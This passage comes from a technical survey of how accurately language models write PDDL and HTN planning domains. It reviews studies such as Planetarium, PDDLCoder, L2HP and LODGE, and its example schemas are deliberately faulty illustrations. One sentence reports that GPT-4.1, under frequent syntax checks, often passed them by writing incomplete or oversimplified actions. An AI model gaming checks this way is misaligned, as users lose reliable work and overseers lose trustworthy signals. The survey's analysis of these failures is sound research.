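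Learning consistently reduced the number of queries, and the learning planner solved at least as many problems as the one without learning. Fewer queries mean fewer chances for a wrong answer. If each answer were right 90% of the time (an invented figure), five separate queries would all succeed in about 59% of cases, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A planner that queried once and reused the answer would succeed in 90%.

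Neither version solved every problem, and both did badly when the top-level method was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write one long plan without a mistake. The learned methods are also narrow because each is a fixed sequence of actions. A method learned from a location with two survivors rescues exactly two, so a location with three requires another query.

### Delete effects and variables that share an object

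Xu and Muñoz-Avila claim that regression guarantees the correctness of the learned methods themselves, as well as of the plans. Their printed formula doesn't quite support this. If the decomposition has $m$ actions and $R_i$ stands for the conditions required before action $i$, the formula amounts to

$$R_i = (R_{i+1} \setminus add_i) \cup pre_i \quad \text{for } 1 \le i < m, \qquad R_m = \mathit{eff}(t)$$

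This skips the last action, because $R_m$ contains the conditions that must hold after that action, not before it. In the delivery example, the learned method would require the package to be at both the shop and the depot, so it would never apply. Since the learned methods did reduce the number of queries, the software presumably starts one step later. Hogg's version does so explicitly, since regressing a goal through an empty plan gives back the goal.

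The formula also does not check delete effects. If all conditions are positive, this makes no difference for the original objects, because the actions have just succeeded without deleting any fact that was still needed, and the same actions on the same objects always delete the same facts. But once variables replace the objects, two variables can stand for the same object, and an action may then delete a fact that the method relies on.

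Suppose a task is to take package p from s to d while truck u stays at s in reserve. Its declared effects are at(p, d) and at(u, s). In the original run, truck1 makes the delivery and truck2 stays at the depot. Regression and the replacement of objects by variables produce a method with the subtasks load, drive and unload and these preconditions:

at(?p, ?s), at(?t, ?s), at(?u, ?s), sameCity(?s, ?d)

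Later, only truck1 is at the depot, and the task names it as the reserve. Nothing prevents ?t and ?u from both standing for truck1. All four preconditions hold and all three actions can run, but the reserve truck ends up at the shop. Chen and colleagues' condition on delete effects wouldn't have prevented this, because they apply it to the original plan, which used two different trucks.

The verifier task still catches the error. It requires at(truck1, depot), which is false, so the branch fails. The planner therefore remains sound, although the learned method is wrong. Hogg describes an option called strong generalization, which adds preconditions requiring different variables to stand for different objects. Here it would add the condition that ?t and ?u differ. However, some methods then don't apply in situations where they would have worked.

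A mistake in the declared effects is more serious, because the learning procedure also relies on them. Xu and Muñoz-Avila give every task a termination method, which does nothing and applies when the declared effects already hold. If the declared effect of truckTransport is mistakenly that a truck is at the destination, a delivery to a shop where any truck is already parked counts as complete without any action.

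The paper's example for the task checkSurvivors shows how easily such a condition can be wrong. The termination method should apply when no survivors remain at a location, and its printed precondition is not(at(?survivor, ?loc)). But under the paper's definition, a method applies if any one choice of objects satisfies its preconditions. If Maria is already safe and John is still at the location, choosing Maria satisfies the condition, and the planner could leave John behind. A verifier task with the same condition would also pass. The software may well test the intended condition rather than the printed one.

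Learning can also make an unwanted side effect recur. If ChatGPT's first decomposition brings a second package along to the shop, the learned method includes loading and unloading that package. The planner can then take an extra package on any later delivery when one is waiting at the depot, and the verifier task passes each time.

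## Errors found in actions written by language models

ChatHTN relies on hand-written actions. If a language model writes the actions instead, the practical value of a soundness proof depends on how often the model gets them wrong. Researchers have measured this since 2023, and their results range from almost no errors to almost no successes, partly because the studies define success differently.

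### Four levels of success

A generated domain model can succeed at four levels, each more demanding than the one before:

- The file parses, so planning software can read it.
- A planner finds a plan for a given problem.
- That plan also works in a reference model, a trusted domain model that experts have usually written.
- The generated model is equivalent to the reference model. For every problem, both accept the same plans, apart from differences in names.

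The single-package delivery example shows how a model can pass one level and fail the next. The results in the table are for a planner that returns a shortest plan.

| Domain file | Parses | Plan found | Plan works | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive lacks a closing bracket | No | – | – | – |
| drive also requires hasFuel(t) | Yes | None | – | No |
| unloadTruck doesn't require at(t, l) | Yes | load, unload | No | No |
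| drive doesn't require sameCity(s, d) | Yes | load, drive, unload | Yes | No |
| Correct file | Yes | load, drive, unload | Yes | Yes |

A parser catches only the missing bracket. Running a planner also reveals the fuel precondition error. A developer can catch the error in unloadTruck by comparing the domain model with a reference model, or by reading the plan and noticing that the truck never leaves the depot. Tests that stay within one city don't reveal the missing sameCity condition.

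### Fifty-nine errors in 41 actions

Guan and colleagues had graduate students who knew PDDL correct the schemas that GPT-4 wrote in May 2023, and counted each correction as one error. They also gave the same schema-writing task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and literals | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5-Turbo errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 | at least 218 |
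| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld (changing a wheel) | 13 | 108 | 4 | at least 94 |
| Total | 41 | 433 | 59 | at least 350 |

A literal is a fact or a negated fact in a precondition or effect. The third column counts the entries in the corrected models, to show their size. GPT-4 made about one error for every five entries in the household domain, compared with one for every 27 in both Logistics and Tyreworld. Logistics and Tyreworld come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen versions of them during training. The researchers created the household domain themselves and gave it stricter physical conditions than similar test domains have.

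Only three of the 59 errors were syntax errors. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. Some corrections made no difference to planning. For example, GPT-4 sometimes required an object to be "pickupable" when the schema already required the robot to be holding it. The total is therefore best read as a measure of how much GPT-4's draft differed from a clean model.

The more serious errors concerned how actions affect each other. When GPT-4 wrote the action for picking something up from a piece of furniture, it didn't consider that other objects might be stacked on top. It had the predicates it needed, because it had already written an action for stacking objects. A simplified reconstruction of the schema looks like this:

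```
(:action pickUpFromFurniture
  :parameters (?r - robot ?o - householdObject
               ?f - furnitureAppliance)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r ?f) (object-in-on ?o ?f)
                     (pickupable ?o) (hand-empty ?r))
  :effect (and (robot-holding ?r ?o)
               (not (object-in-on ?o ?f))
               (not (hand-empty ?r))))
```

Every line of the action is correct, but it lacks a precondition such as `(object-clear ?o)`, so a planner can have the robot pull a plate out from under a pile of bowls.

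GPT-4 also had trouble with mashing food. In one schema it listed a fact and its negation as effects of the same action, and elsewhere it forgot that nobody can pick up a potato once it is mashed. The following reconstruction combines the two mistakes:

```
(:action mashWithBlender
  :parameters (?x - householdObject ?b - householdObject)
  :precondition (and (object-in-receptacle ?x ?b))
  :effect (and (mashed ?x)
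               (object-in-receptacle ?x ?b)
               (not (object-in-receptacle ?x ?b))))
```

The standard execution rule applies deletions before additions, so the food stays in the blender and the last line does nothing. This is harmless only if the food really does stay there. The action also lacks the effect (not (pickupable ?x)), so a later action can treat the mash as a solid object.

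GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after people found each one and described it in plain English. This took 59 messages because one correction had to be repeated and GPT-4 introduced a new error in two other cases.

Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 only minimal descriptions of the household actions and counted around 45 errors. The students had no stated constraints to compare these schemas with, so they judged only whether the actions connected properly with one another. The count therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 did better with less information.

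### Solvable files for the wrong problem

After people corrected the domain models, a conventional planner solved all 21 logistics tasks and about 95% of the 27 household tasks. The few failures occurred because GPT-4 mistranslated the user's goal, and a correct domain file doesn't help if the problem file states the wrong goal.

Suppose a dispatcher asks for pkg1 to go from the depot to the shop, and a language model writes the goal as at(pkg1, depot). The file parses, and the problem is solvable because the empty plan already satisfies the goal. VAL accepts that plan because neither VAL nor the planner receives the dispatcher's request.

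*Planetarium* (2024) introduced a benchmark that measures this kind of mistake. A language model reads an English description of a problem in a known domain and writes the PDDL problem file. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. About 70% of the files therefore defined a solvable problem that differed from the one in the description.

*Planetarium* decides whether a file is correct by comparing it with a reference file. It turns both into graphs of objects and facts, fills in whatever the goals leave implicit, and checks whether the graphs match, ignoring names. The check needs special code for each domain, and the benchmark covers only three: Blocks World, Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots painting a floor).

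Newer models have nearly closed this gap. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a 2026 workshop paper, Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave three language models up to three attempts at each problem file. Their system accepted a file if it parsed, used the domain's predicates correctly, led to a plan that passed VAL, and passed review by a language model critic. They then compared the final files with reference files using Planetarium's equivalence test and a stricter test of whether both files list the same facts once their objects are matched. The table shows the results for prompts without a worked example.

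| Problems | Language model | Accepted | Equivalent | Same facts listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| Planetarium | Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| With numbers or durations | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | not tested | 0% |
| With numbers or durations | GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | not tested | 6.7% |
| With numbers or durations | Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | not tested | 25.0% |

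All of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files were equivalent to the reference files, although almost a quarter of them listed different facts. For example, adding sameCity(depot, shop) to the goal of the delivery problem changes the file but not the solutions, because no action affects that fact. The low scores in the last column therefore don't prove that the files with numbers or durations were wrong.

High acceptance rates don't prove that the files were correct. When the researchers read 24 files themselves, they agreed with the critic on only 13. Three of the 12 files the critic had accepted didn't match the description. For problems with numbers or durations, the true accuracy remains unknown.

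Acceptance can rise while accuracy falls. On a different set of classical problems, rounds of feedback raised GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rate slightly, from 40.0% to 41.7%, while the share of files that listed the same facts as the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%.

Rosa and colleagues also note that many of the descriptions are formal and already close to the structure of a PDDL file, so an ordinary user's request would probably be harder. They gave every language model a correct domain file, so the near-perfect scores are encouraging for systems in which experts write the actions, but they don't measure whether the same models could write the actions themselves.

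### Why syntax improves faster than meaning

When a language model writes the domain file too, feedback removes syntax errors much more reliably than semantic errors. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) tested open-weight models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, which earlier work had found almost incapable of writing PDDL. They counted a result as semantically correct if a planner found a plan and VAL accepted it against the reference files. On Blocks World, their best procedure cut the syntax errors of Qwen-3 32B by 97% but its semantic errors by only 47%.

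A parser can report a missing bracket or an undefined predicate, which the language model can then fix. A missing precondition goes unreported because the file still parses without it. Kagitha and colleagues found that most of the semantic errors their procedure fixed were in the domain files, where actions lacked parameters or had wrong preconditions and effects.

Some of the feedback in the procedure came from a plan validator. A sound planner's plan always passes validation against the files the planner used, so the validator presumably checked plans against the reference files instead. If so, a user without a reference model should expect a reduction smaller than 47%.

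In another experiment, they restricted Qwen-2.5-32B to words that PDDL's grammar allows at each point, which made syntax errors impossible. Still, 98% of the resulting Blocks World files had semantic errors.

Some errors that look like misunderstandings of the domain come from unfamiliarity with PDDL. In *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation*, Wang and Zhang (2025) gave models relevant extracts from a PDDL manual. For Llama-4-Maverick on Blocks World, the share of files that parsed rose from 0% to over 90%, and the share that led to correct plans rose from 0% to over 80%. The model could evidently describe this simple domain once it had guidance on PDDL. But in Logistics, adding the manual to the repair step raised the share of files that parsed by three percentage points and lowered the share that led to correct plans by one. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks,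 the share that led to correct plans stayed at or near zero.

Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu ran a broader test, on about 100 domains, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, another 2026 workshop paper. They compared three ways of generating a domain with nine language models. The models received descriptions of the predicates as well as the actions, so they had less to invent than GPT-4 did in 2023. The table gives averages over the nine models, and "after correction" means after up to three rounds of error messages.

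| What the model writes in one step | Parses at first | Parses after correction | Precondition score after correction | Effect score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole domain | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| One action | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| One part of an action | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 | 70.0 |

The scores are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the reference schemas on a scale from 0 to 100. If $P$ is the share of the generated preconditions that appear in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference preconditions that the model generated, then

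$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Parsing failures explain little of the shortfall, even though files that don't parse seem to count as zero. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one action at a time, 99% of the domains parsed, but the precondition score was only 69.4.

An F1 score below 100 doesn't always mean that a schema behaves wrongly, because a redundant precondition lowers the score without affecting any plan. The score also doesn't show whether a schema is too permissive or too restrictive. If drive has only the precondition at(t, s), then $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, which gives a score of about 67. If it has both correct preconditions and also requires hasFuel(t), then $P = 2/3$ and $R = 1$, and the score is 80. The first schema allows trucks to drive to unreachable cities, while the second can prevent them from making valid trips. An average of many such scores doesn't show which kind of error lowered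 it.

Checking syntax more often can make the meaning of the actions less accurate. Tantakoun and colleagues checked the syntax after every action as well as at the end. When GPT-4.1 wrote one action at a time, the extra checks raised the share of domains that parsed before the final corrections from 63% to 84%. But after those corrections, the precondition score was 59.6, compared with 64.5 without the extra checks. They found that the model often passed the checks by writing incomplete or oversimplified actions.

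### Plans that fail in the reference domain

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) reports whether each attempt ended at the parser, at the planner, with a plan that failed or with a plan that worked. In this system, a language model agent edits PDDL files and can call a parser and a planner as often as it needs, up to 50 steps. It can also ask a second language-model component to review a plan. The agent receives a general description of the domain, the action names, the objects, the starting state and the goal, but no predicates, preconditions or effects. The final plan runs in a simulator built from the reference model, which the agent never sees. The test had 106 problems in four domains.

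| Language model | Doesn't parse | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works | Share of found plans that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 | 82% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 66 | 17 | 22 | 1 | 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The last column matters most to someone who has a plan but no reference model, because it covers cases where the planner found a plan for the generated files. About one in 11 of these plans failed with DeepSeek v4 Flash, and almost one in three failed with Gemma 4. Translation errors may explain a few of the failures, since a language model also translated each plan into the simulator's format. After the same translation, 98.1% of plans from the reference files succeeded.

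One of the four domains, Ring and Peg, is new, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had published it before the tests. A robot arm has to move coloured rings to pegs of the same colour. The description doesn't say that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another one, and the models often failed to infer it. A pick action with this error might read:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?r - ring ?p - peg)
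  :precondition (and (arm-at ?p) (on ?r ?p) (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?r)
               (not (on ?r ?p)) (not (gripper-empty))))
```

In the paper's sample problem, the red ring starts on the pink peg, the green ring on the yellow peg and the blue ring on the red peg. A correct solution takes at least 12 actions, because for each ring the arm has to move to it, pick it up, move to the correct peg and put it down. The faulty schema allows a solution with 11, because if the arm puts the red ring on the red peg first, the blue ring is directly underneath and the arm can pick it up without moving. Every optimal plan in the faulty model uses this shortcut and fails in the real domain. PDDLCoder's planner returns the first plan it finds, and that plan may move the blue ring first, in which case the error goes unnoticed.

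DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate in Ring and Peg fell from 93.3% to 40% without the component that reviews plans. The parser and the planner were still available, but neither can detect a physically impossible plan.

Laule and colleagues don't claim that any of the generated models is equivalent to its reference model. Each problem had its own domain file, and a file that produced a working plan for one problem might fail on the next. Someone who wants to reuse a domain file therefore can't assume that all 95 successes came from correct domain models.

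Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 only on writing problem files, not actions. The 100-domain comparison used models from 2025 or earlier, and PDDLCoder's tests used open-weight models. Stronger models may well make fewer mistakes in actions, but these studies didn't test them on that task.

### Permissive or restrictive errors

For a user who relies on validated plans, whether errors make the model too permissive or too restrictive matters more than how many there are, because only permissive errors let bad plans pass validation. Two tests can reveal which kind is present, provided that the problem file is correct and the generated model's actions correspond to those in the reference model. The generated model is too permissive somewhere if a plan found in it fails in the reference model, and too restrictive somewhere if a plan found in the reference model fails in it.

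*SPAR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) ran both tests on 30 drone domains, covering jobs such as delivery, inspection and watering plants. GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-Chat wrote a domain file for each, using four prompting methods. Each domain had nine problems. With the best method, a planner found plans for 257 of the 270 problems (95.19%).

"Feasibility" is the share of generated plans that run in the reference domain, and "interpretability" is the share of reference plans that run in the generated domain. Interpretability was consistently higher, as one would expect if the errors mainly made the generated domains too permissive.

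In the two-package problem, for example, when drive lacks its delete effect, the planner's five-action plan fails in the reference model, but the correct six-action plan runs in both models. This permissive error therefore lowers feasibility but leaves interpretability at 100%.

An error that makes an action too restrictive usually affects the tests differently. If the drive action requires fuel that no truck has, the reference plan fails in the generated model, and there is no generated plan to test. If the researchers counted such a problem as a failure in both directions, the error lowered both scores equally and can't explain the gap between them.

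Errors in the problem files could also explain the gap, because the language model in this study wrote those files for its own domains. If it leaves out half of the goal, the planner returns a plan that stops too early and fails in the reference domain, while the full reference plan still passes in the generated one. This produces the same gap as permissive actions, even though every action is correct.

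Some of the errors may also come from gaps in the instructions. Huang and colleagues deliberately allowed descriptions that left out some preconditions and effects, as a non-expert's would. If the reference domain forbids flying below a certain battery level but the description leaves this out, a model that omits the condition has followed its instructions. The resulting domain is still too permissive to use safely, but a better description would fix it.

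The choice of plans also matters, because a planner searching a faulty model tends to find the shortcuts its faults allow, whereas the reference plan comes from a search unaffected by those faults. The gap may therefore overstate how common permissive errors are in the files, though not how often they lead to invalid plans. The researchers also fixed by hand any syntax errors that remained after automatic correction, which may have affected both scores.

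Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions score lower than effects because people usually state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. A model that misses an implicit condition writes a schema that is too permissive. When the researchers asked language models to review generated actions, the reviewers often recommended removing necessary predicates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reviewer, the precondition score fell from 65.9 to 55.2, even though the researchers had explicitly asked it whether any preconditions were missing.

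PDDLCoder's results look even more one-sided. Across all six models, 136 attempts ended in a plan that failed and only 28 in no plan at all. This comparison is biased because the agent sees when the planner finds no plan and keeps editing until the planner finds one, so restrictive errors trigger repairs that permissive errors don't.

The same study allows a rough check of this effect, using DeepSeek v4 Flash with different sets of tools:

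| Tools available to the agent | Doesn't parse | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing only | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
| Editing, syntax checks and planner | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| All of these and plan review | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |

Adding the syntax checks and the planner reduced the number of attempts that ended at the parser or planner without a plan from 19 to 5. The number of working plans rose by only five, while the number of plans that fail rose by nine. Laule and colleagues ran each version once, so the exact numbers could easily change. Still, a developer who keeps revising a generated domain until the planner returns something should expect most of the remaining errors to be permissive.

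## Errors found in methods and hierarchies written by language models

A hierarchical domain file contains action schemas, so every mistake that language models make in PDDL actions can occur there too. Models can also make mistakes in compound tasks and methods, which researchers have measured far less.

### Seventeen solvable files out of 2,270

*Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* introduces L2HP, a software library for generating hierarchical domain models with language models, and compares the PDDL and HDDL that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for the same 2,270 problems. The problems came from PlanBench and covered five domains. Each included an English description of the actions and their restrictions, the starting situation and the goal, so Gemini had little to add when it wrote PDDL. For HDDL, it also had to invent the compound tasks and methods, because PlanBench has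 none.

Gemini filled in a Markdown template. The library extracted the actions, tasks and methods from it and assembled the files. A planner called Aries then tried to load the files and find a plan.

| Stage reached | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Library could read Gemini's output | 757 (33.4%) | 903 (39.8%) |
| Planner could load the files | 461 (20.3%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| Planner found a plan | 401 (17.7%) | 17 (0.75%) |

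At the second stage, Aries rejected 873 of the 903 hierarchical models that the library had read, compared with 296 of the 757 PDDL models. The researchers attribute this to PlanBench, which describes the actions explicitly but does not indicate any hierarchy.

The first row probably reflects formatting more than planning. In HDDL mode, the library couldn't read any of Gemini's 600 outputs for Blocks World, but it read 423 of 600 for the version of the same domain with misleading names. Misleading names can't make a hierarchy easier to write, so it's more likely that the ordinary names triggered some formatting habit.

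### When a missing subtask raises no error

The researchers sort invalid outputs into four classes and illustrate each with an example from Blocks World:

| Class | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | A parameter reads "a table called ?t" | The library can't read it |
| Syntax error | An object and a type are both named "block" | The planner won't load the files |
| Plan not found | The action that stacks one block on another lacks the effect that the block is now there | The search finds nothing |
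| Incorrect plan found | The method for moving a block to the table lacks the subtask that unstacks it | Nothing |

In the last case the planner returns a plan and no program reports an error, because the planner knows the task only through its method. A missing subtask doesn't always go unnoticed, however. It depends on whether a later action needs what the subtask would have supplied. In the delivery domain, with no state goal, each of the three possible omissions from truckTransportM has a different cause or outcome:

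| Missing subtask | What the planner does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| loadTruck | Finds no plan | unloadTruck needs the package in the truck |
| drive | Finds no plan | unloadTruck needs the truck at the shop |
| unloadTruck | Returns load, drive | No later action needs the package in the shop |

The first two omissions are detected only because the preconditions of unloadTruck are right. Suppose the language model also forgot to require that the truck be at the unloading location. A method without the drive step then yields the plan load, unload, which records the package as being at a shop the truck never visited. Even a state goal of at(pkg1, shop) wouldn't catch this, since the faulty action makes that fact true. Overly permissive actions can therefore hide mistakes in methods, and the two errors are most likely to occur together in a file where one language model wrote both the actions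 and the methods.

L2HP's test doesn't measure how often the fourth class occurred. PlanBench supplies a correct plan for every problem, but the researchers explain that comparing plans wouldn't settle the matter, because a correct model may divide the job into different actions and a wrong model may produce the right plan by coincidence. Anywhere from none to all of the 17 plans found in HDDL could be wrong, and the same is true of the 401 found in PDDL. Translating the plans and running them in a simulator, as Laule and colleagues did for PDDLCoder, would have shown which plans worked.

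The low percentages are also a poor guide to current systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, the researchers used only two hand-made prompt templates, and Gemini received no error messages. Such messages greatly raised the share of PDDL domains that parsed in Tantakoun and colleagues' tests, so they would probably raise the 1.3% figure too. The test also did not involve the kind of hierarchy for which people choose HTN planning. Gemini had to turn each goal into a task and build a hierarchy on top of a domain designed without one, and the researchers note that the result is often shallow or flat.

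### Correcting a hierarchy by running it

*Learning Hierarchical Domain Models through Environment Interaction* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2026) describes LODGE, a system that uses failed robot steps to correct a domain model while a language model is still writing it. LODGE starts with an English instruction and a library of skills that the robot can already execute. The language model writes a goal and a small PDDL domain of abstract actions, and a classical planner finds a plan. The language model then translates each abstract action into skills. If an action needs several skills, the language model writes a more detailed domain model for that action alone.

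These hierarchies differ from HTN methods. A method lists the steps, while an abstract action in LODGE has declared preconditions and effects and leaves the steps to further planning. The planner therefore won't forget the unload if the goal and the actions are right. A more typical problem is that the steps do more than the abstract action declares. If $\mathit{eff}(a)$ stands for the declared effects of the abstract action and $\mathit{eff}(a_{1:k})$ for the combined effects of its $k$ steps, the two levels disagree when

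$$\mathit{eff}(a) \subset \mathit{eff}(a_{1:k})$$

An abstract action deliver(p, s, d) might declare only that the package moves. Its steps also move a truck, so a later part of the plan that needs the truck at the depot will fail. Kienle and colleagues call this a side effect, because deliver doesn't name the truck. An extra effect on an object that the action does name is an overshoot. LODGE checks for both and prompts the language model to revise the abstract action's effects to match its steps. ChatHTN's verifier tasks test only whether the declared effects hold.

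LODGE also runs every planned skill in the environment, checking the action's preconditions beforehand and its predicted effects afterward. If those effects haven't occurred, a recovery module receives the record of how the language model built the domain model and identifies the action to change. LODGE then returns to the level of the hierarchy where that action belongs.

In one example from an earlier version of the system, a robot tries to take a potato out of a fridge and the simulator reports that the door isn't open. The action may need another skill (opening the door) as part of its implementation, or its PDDL definition may be wrong. The language model treated the definition as wrong and added a precondition that furniture with a door must be open. The planner then has to open the fridge first, and the correction also covers cabinets and drawers.

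Kienle and colleagues compared LODGE with two other ways of generating a domain model, using GPT-4.1-mini for all three. Guan and colleagues' procedure, used here without the human corrections, does not interact with the environment, while a 2024 method by Mahdavi and colleagues does. In each cell, the first number is a score for the domain model, from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of tasks solved.

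| Domain | Guan, no corrections | Mahdavi | LODGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.90 / 68% | 0.99 / 98% | 1.00 / 100% |
| Household robot | 0.06 / 0% | 0.20 / 3% | 0.69 / 44% |
| Assembling a lamp | 0.26 / 6% | 0.23 / 17% | 0.78 / 81% |
| Assembling a round table | 0.21 / 15% | 0.11 / 0% | 0.71 / 100% |
| Assembling a square table | 0.16 / 0% | 0.20 / 0% | 0.53 / 20% |
| Assembling a stool and a desk | 0.11 / 0% | 0.16 / 0% | 0.52 / 14% |

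Interaction can't explain the whole improvement, because Mahdavi's method also used it and solved only 3% of the household tasks. LODGE also splits the domain into levels, and for the round table it started from the model it had already learned for the lamp. LODGE solved every round table task with a domain model that scored only 0.71, so success at a task doesn't show that the domain model is correct.

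In tests of the earlier version in the household domain, GPT-4.1-mini working without interaction made an average of 7.3 mistakes in preconditions and 1.3 in effects among the actions needed for a task. With LODGE, these averages fell to 0.8 and 0.2. Missing definitions fell less, from 3.8 to 2.5. These counts cover only errors in actions, so they don't measure how often the decompositions were wrong.

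The same tests offer some evidence that planners find and exploit modelling errors. In the logistics domain, LODGE solved 20 of 21 tasks when GPT-4.1-mini proposed the plans during learning, but only 15 when a classical planner did. The researchers point out that a planner can exploit a flaw in the draft domain that a language model would not use. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the planner's plans worked better, presumably because the model's own plans were poor.

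Running a plan tests only the situations that the plan reaches. It also requires an environment where failures have minor consequences, and a way to tell which facts hold there. In the furniture domains, LODGE had to learn to recognise these facts, which it did by writing small programs and checking them against labels from a vision-language model. In the lamp domain, the finished programs matched the facts perfectly, but a wrong program could make a correct action look faulty or hide a real error.

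### Abstract versions of detailed domains

Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, started from the bottom of the hierarchy instead. They gave GPT-4o a finished PDDL domain, a problem file, a short description and the purpose of the abstraction, and asked for a simpler, higher-level domain and problem. For instance, entering a username and entering a password should become a single login action. GPT-4o was given the correct detailed actions, so any mistakes came from building the upper level.

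Whether such an abstraction is sound depends on a refinement mapping, which translates each abstract action into a small program of detailed actions and each abstract fact into a condition on the detailed state. In essence, an abstraction is sound if three things are true:

- The abstract starting state, once translated, agrees with the detailed one.
- After any sequence of translated actions, an abstract action's preconditions hold exactly when its program can run.
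- Running the program changes the abstract facts exactly as the abstract action's effects describe.

If these conditions hold, every plan found at the upper level has a version that works at the lower level.

The abstract action deliver(p, s, d) shows how the second condition can easily fail. Suppose its preconditions are at(p, s) and sameCity(s, d), and its program is load, drive, unload. Two packages at the depot have to go to the shop. The abstract plan delivers one and then the other, but after the first delivery the only truck is at the shop and can't load the second package. Changing the program so that the truck first drives to the package if necessary makes the abstraction sound, with no change to the abstract domain. A reader therefore can't tell from the abstract domain file alone whether the abstraction is sound.

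Banihashemi and colleagues used VAL to find syntax errors in GPT-4o's output and a planner to look for plans. Human experts then compared each output with a sound abstraction that a knowledge engineer had prepared, and scored whether GPT-4o had merged or removed what it should and kept what it should. They had to do this by hand because a domain can have several good abstractions and GPT-4o chose its own names. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4o for a mapping and didn't formally verify soundness.

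GPT-4o attempted each of 35 new examples five times. The table shows scores averaged over the examples in each category. GPT-4o received a worked example in every category except the first.

| What the abstraction merges or removes | Examples | Correctly changed | Lowest and highest example | Correctly kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details such as a room's view | 10 | 99.7% | 96.9–100% | 99.6% |
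| Alternative actions | 8 | 97.3% | 87.1–100% | 96.0% |
| Sequences of actions | 11 | 80.1% | 48.0–100% | 91.5% |
| Alternative sequences | 6 | 60.8% | 43.9–69.6% | 97.2% |

GPT-4o did worst on the last two rows, which are closest to HTN planning, with its compound tasks and alternative methods. For sequences, it usually merged the actions correctly and the planner found the right abstract plan, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the abstractions would have produced bad plans. A frequent mistake was to keep several facts where one would do, which makes a model clumsy but not necessarily wrong. In the login example, that would mean keeping separate facts for an accepted username and an accepted password where "logged in" is enough.

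Other errors could change what a plan achieves. In a software-development domain, GPT-4o was supposed to merge two ways of fixing bugs and leave drawing a wireframe as a separate action. With a worked example in the prompt, it sometimes merged all three into a general "task". If the goal then required only that some task be done, a plan could meet it by fixing a bug, without drawing the wireframe. In another domain, GPT-4o merged ordering food and cooking into an action named "eat", which could mislead a person reading the plan because neither action includes eating.

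When there were alternative sequences, GPT-4o often joined detailed facts with "or", which the prompt forbade, instead of inventing one abstract fact to cover both. Its explanations of its choices sometimes contradicted the domain it had written, so a reviewer who reads only the explanation may approve a domain that differs from the one in the file.

### What the evidence says about subtle errors

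The numbers above are weaker evidence than they may appear for the claim that language models write hierarchies that look right but are subtly wrong. L2HP measured gross errors. 98.7% of the hierarchical outputs failed before the planner could begin a search, and software reported every one of those failures. The evidence for subtle errors includes an illustrated example of a method missing its unstacking step, but no count of such errors. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also observed the problem when ChatGPT's decompositions conflicted with correct hand-written methods, but they gave no rate. The abstraction scores measure resemblance to an expert's version. None of these studies measured how often a generated method accepts a plan that fails to accomplish its task.

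The rest is inferred from errors in actions. Those errors carry over directly, because an HDDL file also contains actions. Methods can reasonably be expected to be missing preconditions too, since language models have missed unstated conditions when writing actions. The inference is weakest for lists of subtasks, which models may write better than preconditions. Manuals and recipes state their steps far more often than they state what must hold before each one, and GPT-4o handled the actions in its abstractions better than the facts.

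*Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (October 2026) also suggests that task size matters. Its planner collects decompositions from a language model on tiny hand-made problems and turns them into reusable methods, as Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner does during a search, then applies the methods to much larger problems. In a factory domain, the training problems averaged 54 facts and the largest test problems 2,082. The language model's decompositions of small subproblems were generally appropriate, and training yielded the vast majority of the methods needed. Without the training stage, the planner failed on medium and large problems in complex situations. These results are evidence against a general inability of language models to break tasks down, although the planner learned its methods one decomposition at a time, which is easier than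 writing a whole library at once.

Measuring the subtle errors would require a set of English descriptions paired with trusted HTN models, which the L2HP researchers also call for. One could then run plans from the generated methods in the trusted model, and check whether the generated methods can derive the trusted model's plans. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced only 17 solvable files, too few for such a test to be very informative, but a newer language model that received error messages might produce enough.

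## Ways of checking the domain model itself

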